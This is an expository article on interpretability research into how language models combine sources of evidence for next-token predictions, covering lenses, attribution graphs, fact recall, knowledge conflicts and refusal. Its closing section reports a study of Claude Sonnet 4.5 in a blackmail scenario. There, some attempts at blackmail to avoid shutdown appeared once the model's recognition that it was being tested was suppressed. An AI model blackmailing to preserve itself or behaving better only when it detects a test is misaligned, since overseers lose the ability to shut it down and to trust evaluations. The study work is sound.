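Lee, Bang and colleagues tested the method by holding features at raised strengths after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recording the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking. They then checked how many of these each lens had predicted:

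| Model | Logit lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens's advantage was generally larger for features further from the output, where more blocks can respond to them, although the confidence intervals overlap for the two largest models. Even Query Lens missed about 85 to 90 per cent of the tokens. One likely reason is that it extrapolates from a tiny change, while steering makes a large change that can switch later neurons on or off.

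A second version of Query Lens predicts which input tokens activate a feature. It was the best method at this in all four models, but the tokens it predicted matched only 0.6 to 2 per cent of those the feature promoted. A label based on the texts that activate a feature can therefore be accurate and still be almost useless for predicting which next tokens the feature makes more likely.

How strongly a concept is already present also helps predict whether an intervention will work. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the model's representations of concepts such as France and China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. They did the same with sets of months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Failures were most common when the original concept had a weak J-lens component. Countries had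 the strongest components and the best results, while number words had the weakest components and did poorly. The model may calculate with small numbers outside J-space, or represent them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

How strongly a feature affects the output can also depend on how many other features point in similar directions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examined how strongly researchers had to add a sparse-autoencoder direction to the stream before the model's refusal behaviour crossed a set threshold. Features with many close neighbours needed less steering than isolated ones, and researchers could predict this from the autoencoder's weights before steering. The proposed explanation is that steering is never perfectly targeted, so adding one feature's direction also strengthens its neighbours. Some of the effect of an easily steered feature may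 therefore come from concepts other than the one it is labelled with.

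## Several sources that favour the same token

In the text "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "Colosseum" suggests Italy, Rome and ruins, while the word "country" suggests every country, including Italy. Only Italy fits both. A model can find it by adding up the logits that the two words contribute. It can also work in steps, retrieving one fact and using it to look up another, such as going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Models do both, sometimes on the same text, and telling the two methods apart takes careful experiments.

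### Neurons that promote groups of tokens

In 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues described MLPs as building a prediction by promoting concepts, in the form of groups of related tokens. The structure of an MLP makes this possible. If a neuron has activation m and output vector v, its direct contribution to the logit of token a, leaving out normalisation, is

m × (u(a)·v)

The dot product is fixed and only m depends on the text, so a neuron whose output vector points towards the names of countries raises the scores of all of them whenever it is active, by an amount that depends on m. An MLP adds up thousands of these contributions, and each layer revises the distribution implied by the layers before it.

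Such a neuron can make countries more likely than other words, but it can't pick out the right country. That requires a second source.

### Recalling a fact from several sources

*Summing Up the Facts* examines where the other sources come from. The researchers wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "is in the country of", and mainly studied the open model Pythia-2.8b. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, and it was usually the most likely. For each prompt, they also listed other facts about the subject, such as Rome for the Colosseum, and other answers to the same question, such as Spain for the country the Colosseum is in.

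They then measured direct contributions to the logits at the last position. Each attention head draws on several positions, so they could divide its contribution between the tokens of the subject ("The Colosseum") and those of the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens supplied more than ten times as much of the right answer's logit as the relation's tokens did, and a relation head if the relation's tokens supplied more than ten times as much as the subject's. They classed all other heads as mixed.

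| Component | What it promotes | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, relevant or not | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many possible answers to the question | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with the right answer favoured | 27% |
| MLPs | Many possible answers to the question | 30% |

These shares cover the whole dataset. They measure the logit relative to the average token and leave out several components that work against the right answer.

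Subject heads are specialised, and their output depends little on which attribute of the subject the prompt is about. One promotes basketball but no other sport. A subject head still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where the next token should name a country. A head that normally extracts athletes' sports promoted "fight" when applied to the Colosseum.

Relation heads don't use the subject. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important one promoted soccer, tennis and golf, along with ballet, violin and roles, which also relate to "plays". To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with the same heads' outputs from a prompt about a different subject. This did not make predictions about sports worse on average, but for countries it slightly reduced the right answer's lead over the other subject's answer.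 The MLPs at the last position behaved much like relation heads but promoted a wider range of words.

A single mixed head's total contribution can favour a different token than one of its parts does. In the Jordan prompt, the relation's tokens added 1.08 to the logit of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball" through one such head. The subject's tokens added another 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", so "basketball" led in total by 1.43 to 1.35.

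The same thing happens on a larger scale when all the components add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italy, Rome and Spain start with equal logits, that the subject adds 2 to Italy and Rome, and that the relation adds 2 to Italy and Spain:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Relation alone | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

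Neither source alone separates its two candidates, but together they make Italy more than seven times as likely as either alternative, because adding logits multiplies odds. No component has to compute that Italy is the answer to this question.

Wrong candidates keep the support they received from one side, and some of it still shows in the model's output. After the Colosseum prompt, Pythia's most likely tokens were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", in that order. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that this persists through training because, with softmax, a little support for wrong answers barely increases the loss as long as the right answer is well ahead. Another explanation is that adding several simple contributions takes fewer sequential steps than one elaborate computation. Both explanations are speculative.

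To test whether each type of component matters, the researchers removed its direct path to the logits, which prevents later layers from compensating through self-repair. The damage varied widely. For countries, removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, so the right answer's typical probability fell from 60 per cent to under 2. For sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss only from 0.68 to 0.79, and the probability fell from about 51 to 45 per cent. All four types contributed to every relation tested, but some contributed very little to particular ones.

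The researchers found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, but they studied only two relations in those models. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, and the dataset consists mostly of facts with common one-word answers, such as sports and countries. Rarer answers may involve weaker and less clear-cut contributions.

The attention heads' roles were also less distinct in the larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One of its relation heads took information only from the relation's tokens, yet promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Earlier heads had probably already copied the player's sport to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from those tokens to the player's name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player, so part of what looked like a simple sum had depended on an earlier step.

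### Adding and chaining

Two contributions add if each would be the same without the other, and they form a chain if one exists because of the other. Even in Pythia-2.8b, contributions add only in the last stage of recalling a fact. MLPs at the Colosseum's tokens have to look up "Italy" before a head can copy it from those tokens, so these two steps form a short chain.

Some computations can't do without one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, show why for the addition of numbers. Suppose that attention has brought information about two numbers, x and y, to the same position, and that a neuron should become active whenever they add up to 5. The neuron's input is a sum of one term that depends on x and another that depends on y:

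f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y)

It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

since both sides contain the same four terms. If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one on the right must then be positive too, so the neuron also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. A model that wants a feature for "the sum is 5" needs an earlier set of neurons that respond to particular pairs of numbers, and the feature can then collect their outputs.

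In a real model, researchers can test whether two contributions add independently or one feeds into the other by suppressing one and checking whether the other changes. They first have to find the contributions, including those in the middle of the network that direct logit attribution misses.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from the residual stream before that MLP, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a few active features to reconstruct its own input. In the cross-layer version, each feature can help predict the MLP output at its own layer and every later one. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

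These features are an imperfect substitute for the MLPs. When the features replaced every MLP in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly and easy tokens that it predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

For a single prompt, the researchers can make the match exact. They fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values from the original run and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. All the activations and logits are then the same as in the original model, and one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

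effect of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The effects on a feature add up to its input. The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, correction and likely output token, and an arrow for each effect. Pruning the graph removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and label each group. The result is a hypothesis, which they test by changing those features in the original model.

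The method gives a result similar to that of *Summing Up the Facts* for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", despite using different tools and a different model. The 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent. One path in its graph ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other ran from the player's name to features for basketball, which raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path, as expected if the effects of the two paths add together.

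Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the outputs of two chains when it works out 36 + 59. One chain estimates the size of the answer as roughly 92. The other uses a feature for the pair "ends in 6, ends in 9" to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they favour 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers reversed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is still about the right size but ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the feature for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so this pattern isn't exact.

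### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state and then its capital, or it might simply have learned that "Austin" often follows words like "capital" and "Dallas".

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features then jointly activate features that promote "Austin", and also raise its logit directly. Arrows also run straight from the Dallas features to the Austin features, bypassing Texas.

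The researchers tested the groups by setting their features to a negative multiple of their normal strength:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but left the features for capitals largely unchanged. The model named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
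- Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model complete the text with something other than a capital.

In a further test, the researchers took the features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones in the original prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

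Changes in the output are better evidence than changes in other features. For an intervention, the researchers choose a layer and hold everything before it at the values the graph implies. Features before that layer therefore change as the graph predicts even if the graph is wrong, but the word the model produces might not.

These results show that the model represents Texas and that this representation affects the answer. They don't show how much of Austin's logit comes through Texas rather than by the direct route, or how the model gets from Texas to Austin. Later layers may look up the capital of Texas. Alternatively, the Texas features may favour everything Texan and the capital features all capitals, with their contributions adding up as in the Colosseum example.

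### What the graphs leave out

Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph shows what attention copied but not why it copied from that position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, but it omits the interesting part, which is why attention selected that word. Presumably, it did so because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

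This also hides one way of combining concepts. When the model is asked for the antonym of "small", its antonym features seem to act mainly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. The graph can't show this influence on "large", because it shows only direct additions to logits and arrows between features.

The corrections are another gap, because they have effects but the graph can't trace their causes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused a request in scrambled capital letters for password-stealing code, because nearly every node on the scrambled words was a correction. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature can matter because something has switched it off.

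A transcoder that predicts an MLP's output accurately may still calculate it differently from the MLP. In tests of how changes to one feature spread, the graphs' predictions were fairly good for the next few layers but much worse for later ones. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. The Dallas graph shows that a model can use an intermediate fact, but it provides little evidence of how often models do so.

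### Replacing the intermediate fact

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the same idea on more questions and with fewer assumptions about the rest of the network. The swap from spider to ant, which changes the predicted number of legs from 8 to 6, belongs to this set of experiments. The researchers write the relevant part of the stream as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and exchange the two coefficients. The stream becomes

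h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

and everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same. They repeated this at every token position on 50 factual questions with two steps, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that matched the new concept became the most likely token in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

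A J-lens vector captures a concept only approximately, so a swap may leave part of the original concept in place. The failed swaps therefore don't show that the model reached those answers by another route.

A longer calculation gives a different kind of evidence. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires working out 21 and then 42. None of the three numbers ranks high in the J-lens during the first third of the network. They then rise together before separating at about 71 per cent of the depth. 21 reaches the top first, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that each number also affects the calculation at these depths.

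The additive account of facts, in which every source contributes by raising the logit of the right answer, can't easily explain this order. Here 21 and 42 are wrong answers, and raising their logits would make 49 less likely. They are useful because later layers take them as inputs.

Even so, an intermediate result may also make the model more likely to output that result. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 by default directly raise the logit of 9, the wrong answer. When features that detect a remaining multiplication are also active, the 4 + 5 features activate others that lead to 27, and so indirectly support the right answer too.

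### Could a successful swap still be a sum?

Neel Nanda, who also worked on *Summing Up the Facts*, considered a rival explanation of the results on two-step facts. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might compute in parallel that the answer should be a capital and that champagne is French, then add the two results. It would then predict "Paris" because Paris is both French and a capital, without looking up the capital of France.

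In vectors, this means that the direction for "Paris" is roughly a direction for Frenchness plus one for capitals, while "France" is Frenchness plus a direction for countries:

Paris ≈ f + k, France ≈ f + n

Beijing ≈ g + k, China ≈ g + n

f stands for Frenchness, g for Chineseness, k for capitals and n for countries. Exchanging France for China replaces f with g. If the capital direction is still present, the model answers "Beijing". The swap succeeds without a second step, so a success rate of 70 per cent can't by itself rule out a sum. The California experiment has the same weakness. A cruder version of the objection is that the vectors for France and Paris are similar, so swapping the country also swaps some of the capital.

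The two accounts imply different results when researchers swap the answer itself. Under the additive account, the difference between "Beijing" and "Paris" is g − f, the same as the difference between "China" and "France". Since a swap moves the stream along the difference between two vectors, exchanging the capitals should do nearly the same thing as exchanging the countries, and both swaps should work at the same layers. If the two vectors in each pair are equally long, the formula above makes the swaps identical.

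If the model instead looks up the capital, there should be a stage at which it has identified France but not yet Paris. Exchanging the countries at that stage redirects the lookup. Exchanging the capitals does little, because neither capital is strongly present yet.

The Anthropic researchers compared the two swaps over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda takes this as good evidence against both versions of the objection. The result rules out the simplest sum as a general explanation, but it comes from trials in which the swap succeeded, and because the figure is a median, the model may still retrieve some individual facts in one step.

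Another experiment is harder to explain as a sum. The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and read that the last result had made it either happy or sad. It had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these plans changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. Unlike "Paris", which may be close to the sum of "France" and "capital", the letter A has no general link with the word "repeat". The model most likely combined the plan with its memory of the last choice.

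Nanda's group tested an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. On some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate. Qwen may have answered those questions with a sum, or from a direct association like the one between Dallas and Austin.

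## Sources that disagree: stored facts, context and refusal

The words "Colosseum" and "country" both make "Italy" more likely, but sources can also favour different tokens. When a text contradicts a fact the model has stored, the text supports one token and the model's weights support another. An idiom can create a conflict without any false statement. After "When the old farmer kicked the bucket, his", the literal reading makes "foot" more likely and the figurative reading makes "widow" more likely.

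In the simplest case, each source raises the logit of its own candidate, and the candidate with the larger total becomes the more likely prediction. Some attention heads can also change the outcome by lowering the logit of a token that other components have raised. In other cases, a head settles the conflict earlier by copying from one place in the text instead of another.

### A false statement in the prompt

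Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The factual continuation is "Apple" and the counterfactual one is "Google". Each answer was a single token, so the researchers could follow both logits through the network with the logit lens. At the output, the counterfactual token was more likely than the factual one in 96 per cent of prompts.

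In the early layers, the factual token's logit is highest at the subject, "iPhone", where the first MLP roughly doubles it, and the counterfactual token's logit is highest at the word "Google" itself. At the last position, both logits rise from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the output. Most of this rise is common to both, so it doesn't affect the odds between them. The gap in favour of the counterfactual token opens after the fifth layer and then widens, mainly because of attention rather than the MLPs.

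Several heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favour the counterfactual token. Two others, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), account for about 70 per cent of the opposing effect. These two heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit more than any other head does. They do not especially promote "Apple", as they would if they copied it from the subject's position.

"Apple" can overtake "Google" this way without any increase in its own logit. Suppose the logit for "Google" is two units higher, which makes "Google" 7.4 times as likely as "Apple". If a head lowers the "Google" logit by three units, "Apple" leads by one unit and is 2.7 times as likely. Every other token, such as "Microsoft", gains on "Google" by the same factor as "Apple" does.

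The researchers multiplied by five the attention weight that each of the two heads in GPT-2 small gave to the false answer from the last position. This raised the share of prompts in which the factual token won from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30 to 50 per cent. Removing the two heads from GPT-2 small lowered the share of factual answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. The removal is better evidence of what the heads normally contribute, because the fivefold increase produces attention weights that no longer sum to one.

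### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already worked out what L10H7 does in ordinary text in *Copy Suppression*. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

An attention head's query vector, computed from the stream at the current position, is compared with a key vector at each available position to determine where the head attends. The researchers gave L10H7 a query made from a single token's unembedding vector. For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, the best-matching key belonged to the same token. The head therefore tends to attend to earlier copies of whatever the model is about to predict. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, attending to the token puts its logit among the ten that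 the head lowers most.

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the head's behaviour this explains by removing everything from its output except copy suppression. They measured how far this moved the next-token distribution on ordinary web text, and compared that with the effect of removing the head's whole direct contribution. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's behaviour. It is less clear what determines how strongly the head acts in a given text.

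In the iPhone prompt, then, L10H7 lowers "Google" because the model is about to repeat it, not because the statement is false. If the prompt had said that Apple developed the iPhone, the head would presumably have lowered "Apple". Lowering repeated words still helps on average, because the components that copy words often raise them too much. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the head lowers "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

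Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's name-copying task. Without the three heads that copy the right name, L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress, which accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads.

### A replication on other prompts and a newer model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The model was supposed to complete every prompt correctly without the false statement, but they found that GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. With corrected datasets, most of the main results held for both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Attention mattered more than the MLPs, a few heads dominated, and the factual token gained mostly because those heads suppressed the token from the false statement.

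The claim that factual information comes from the subject's position did not hold in Pythia, and in GPT-2 the pattern may have a trivial cause. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and many of their subjects contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can have a high logit for "Honda" at the word "Honda" without using a stored fact. In prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer, neither candidate answer had a high logit at the subject.

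Increasing the two heads' attention made factual answers the majority only for cars, computers, and the internet and telecoms. In all other categories, GPT-2 still mostly repeated the false statement.

Phrasing mattered even more. The researchers replaced "Redefine" with other words and, in a separate test, replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows what share of the answers matching one of the two candidates were factual.

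| Prompt for GPT-2 small | Unmodified model | Attention of the two heads multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| "Review", then a repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", then a repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Validate", then a repeated sentence | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question had about as large an effect as changing the heads, so much of the false answer's original advantage came from the model completing a repeated sentence the same way as before. When the question was combined with the change to the heads, more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts produced an answer that was neither candidate. Suppression should have this effect, because lowering the score for "Google" raises the probability of every other token, not only "Apple".

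The method worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tried switching off the one head that strongly favoured the counterfactual token and, separately, increasing the attention of the two heads that most favoured the factual one. Both changes had a mild effect, raising factual answers from 15 to at most 22 per cent. The competition in Llama may involve more heads, or the logit lens may fail to identify the important ones. About half of each candidate's final logit appeared only in the last layer, which suggests that the lens misses much of what happens in earlier layers.

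### Heads that support both sides

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that models have separate "memory heads", which promote stored facts, and "context heads", which promote information from the text. It suggested that conflicts arise in later layers, where the two streams merge. Removing selected context heads increased the use of stored facts by 44.0 per cent, and removing selected memory heads increased the use of the text by 38.5 per cent.

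Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can promote the stored answer with one prompt and the answer given in the context with another. They asked the open model Gemma-2b about capital cities, after either one false sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. They then removed heads one at a time. With the single sentence, removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13, as removing a memory head would. With the paragraph, removing the same head lowered that probability by 0.17. Two of the four heads with the largest effects in the single-sentence test had the opposite effect in the paragraph test.

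Because a head's role depends on its input, removing one head can change what later heads do. In the paragraph version, removing the most effective head raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of the ten alone had raised it.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model twice. They recorded the outputs of selected heads during a normal run, then added scaled copies of those outputs during a second run. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma gave the stored answer after a false paragraph 0.2 per cent of the time. The two-run method raised this to 73.4 per cent, close to the unmodified model's 78.1 per cent with no false statement. The model therefore still retrieved most of these facts after reading the false paragraph, even though it almost never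 gave them in its answers.

The researchers also showed mathematically how one head can support both sides. In their simplified transformer, the last head can attend to the subject of a stored fact or to a word from the text that it could copy. Let C₁ be the attention score of the word from the text and C₂ the score of the subject. Let C₃ and C₄ be how strongly the head turns each of these into a logit for the corresponding answer. Attention weights come from a softmax, so they are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The stored answer wins if

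exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and the answer from the text wins otherwise. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training on both copying and factual recall produces such a head.

A small difference in attention scores can have a large effect on the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C₃ and C₄ are both 10, the word from the text has a score of 2, and the subject has a score of 1. If no other position matters, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the head adds 7.3 to the logit of the answer from the text and 2.7 to the logit of the stored answer. The answer from the text is then about 100 times as likely as the stored one, and swapping the two scores would reverse the odds.

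A model can also store conflicting facts in its weights, for instance because its training data contained different answers to the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traced this kind of conflict to the last few layers of all four models tested, and to a subset of the attention heads there. The conflict was more concentrated in particular heads in some models than in others.

### How often the text wins

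The largest comparison of models so far found no general rule for whether a model follows the text or the stored fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models from four families on false statements about capitals, authors, languages and other facts. Their main test used 47,299 prompts about capitals, each with a false statement followed by a question.

Larger models gave the stored answer more often, though how much more varied between families. Small models did so less often partly because they store fewer facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the books' authors even without a false statement, so they had no stored answer to give instead of the one in the text. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name at least 85 per cent of them.

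Most of the models also favored the stored answer more often for frequently mentioned countries, as expected if repetition during training strengthens a fact. But Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed essentially no such relation. Its training data may have included even less frequently mentioned countries often enough for it to store their capitals firmly. Or the frequency measure, which came from general text, may not match Qwen's training data.

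Post-training had no consistent effect on the share of stored answers. Averaged over all kinds of fact, it lowered the share by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the version trained to follow instructions and lowered it by 5.0 points in the version trained for reasoning.

The wording of the question could outweigh all of this. For the same model and false statement, changing the wording shifted the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, the share differed greatly between a plain question and an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

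Other text in the prompt also affects whether the model gives the false answer. Expanding the false statement into a coherent passage made the false answer more common in all 31 models. Unrelated text had less predictable effects. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of giving the false answer from 29 per cent to 93 per cent. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same text made the false answer much less common.

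Irrelevant text can weaken a stored answer even when nothing contradicts that answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2024 study that tested six models on questions they had already answered correctly, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. When an unrelated passage came before the question, the models stopped answering correctly in more than 60 per cent of cases.

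These results make it hard to say that any model generally relies more on stored facts than on context, or the reverse. In Fouilhé and colleagues' logit-lens measurements, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, so the wording of the question and the surrounding text can influence the outcome over many earlier layers.

### Known names and the default "can't answer" response

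A conflict can also arise between answering and declining to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name belongs to no well-known athlete. When the model had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the question in a conversation, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

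In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further, and these also seem to be active by default when a name appears.

When a prompt asks about Michael Jordan, features that respond to known names and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, which allows the model to predict "Basketball". Recognising a name therefore helps the model answer both by giving it access to the stored fact and by suppressing the features that promote an apology.

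When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline to answer. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

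This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher, for whom the known-answer features were inactive.

These graphs hold attention fixed, so they show only how the features inhibit one another. Ferrando and colleagues found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that attention is involved too. They used sparse autoencoders to identify directions for known and unknown people, places and other entities. These directions disrupt the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the last position. If those heads don't carry a fact forward, it can't add to the logits there, however firmly the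 model has stored it. The autoencoders were trained on a base model, but the directions also affected whether the chat version declined to answer, so post-training seems to have reused something the base model had already learned.

### Correct answers that the model withholds

Attention is central to a preliminary experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When the researchers added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

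After a harmful statement, the model usually still seemed to represent the correct option as correct. A feature that normally responds to correct answers was weaker overall, but in about 93 per cent of cases it responded more strongly to the correct option than to the wrong one.

The heads that normally copy the correct option's letter to the end of the prompt attended about equally to the two options, often slightly more to the wrong one. If the model had selected the correct option as usual and reversed its choice in a late layer, these heads should still have attended mainly to the correct option.

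The researchers traced the change to how these heads calculate attention scores. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is roughly a sum of contributions from several features. The score is therefore roughly a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one from the position where an answer is needed and one from the option. For an ordinary question, a feature for needing an answer combines with the correct-answer feature to raise the correct option's score. After a harmful statement, this pair still raises the score, but a refusal-related feature combines with features for harmful content to lower it. The two effects can roughly cancel, in which case the softmax gives the correct option little more attention than the others.

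The overall accuracy of 48.1 per cent fits this. With two options, random guessing would score about 50 per cent and always choosing the wrong option would score zero, so it seems more likely that the model lost its reliable preference for the correct answer than that it consistently chose the wrong one. The model could also have reliably got some questions right and others wrong, which would average out to a similar score.

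The final logits alone would give a misleading picture of this conflict. The heads raise the logit of whichever letter they copy, so a correct answer that receives less attention than a competing one doesn't get its usual increase at the output.

The base model still answered every question correctly after the harmful statements, so post-training must have caused the change in behaviour, although it may have adapted a mechanism the base model already had. The researchers also found signs of a similar interaction when users described medical symptoms or asked for help with fraud, but they didn't study those cases in detail.

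### Recognising a test

In longer responses, several considerations can favour the same decision, and removing one may show how much the others contribute. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test. The model acts as an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as artificial.

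The researchers removed the J-lens directions for a list of words related to tests and fiction, then let the model write 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario:

| | Unmodified model | Test-related concepts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The increase to 13 attempts, or about 7 per cent, suggests that the model declines partly because it recognises the test. There are other reasons too, since the modified model still declined in the large majority of responses. Its reasoning in those cases appealed to ethical principles, for example that blackmail is wrong whatever the model's situation.

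Neel Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that removing the direction for a word such as "fake" also makes the model less likely to write that word. Once the model has written that a scenario looks fake, that statement is part of the text and affects every later token. The intervention could therefore work partly by changing what the model writes in its reasoning, not only what it represents internally. Experiments that measure a single next-token distribution avoid this problem because the model hasn't yet sampled anything.

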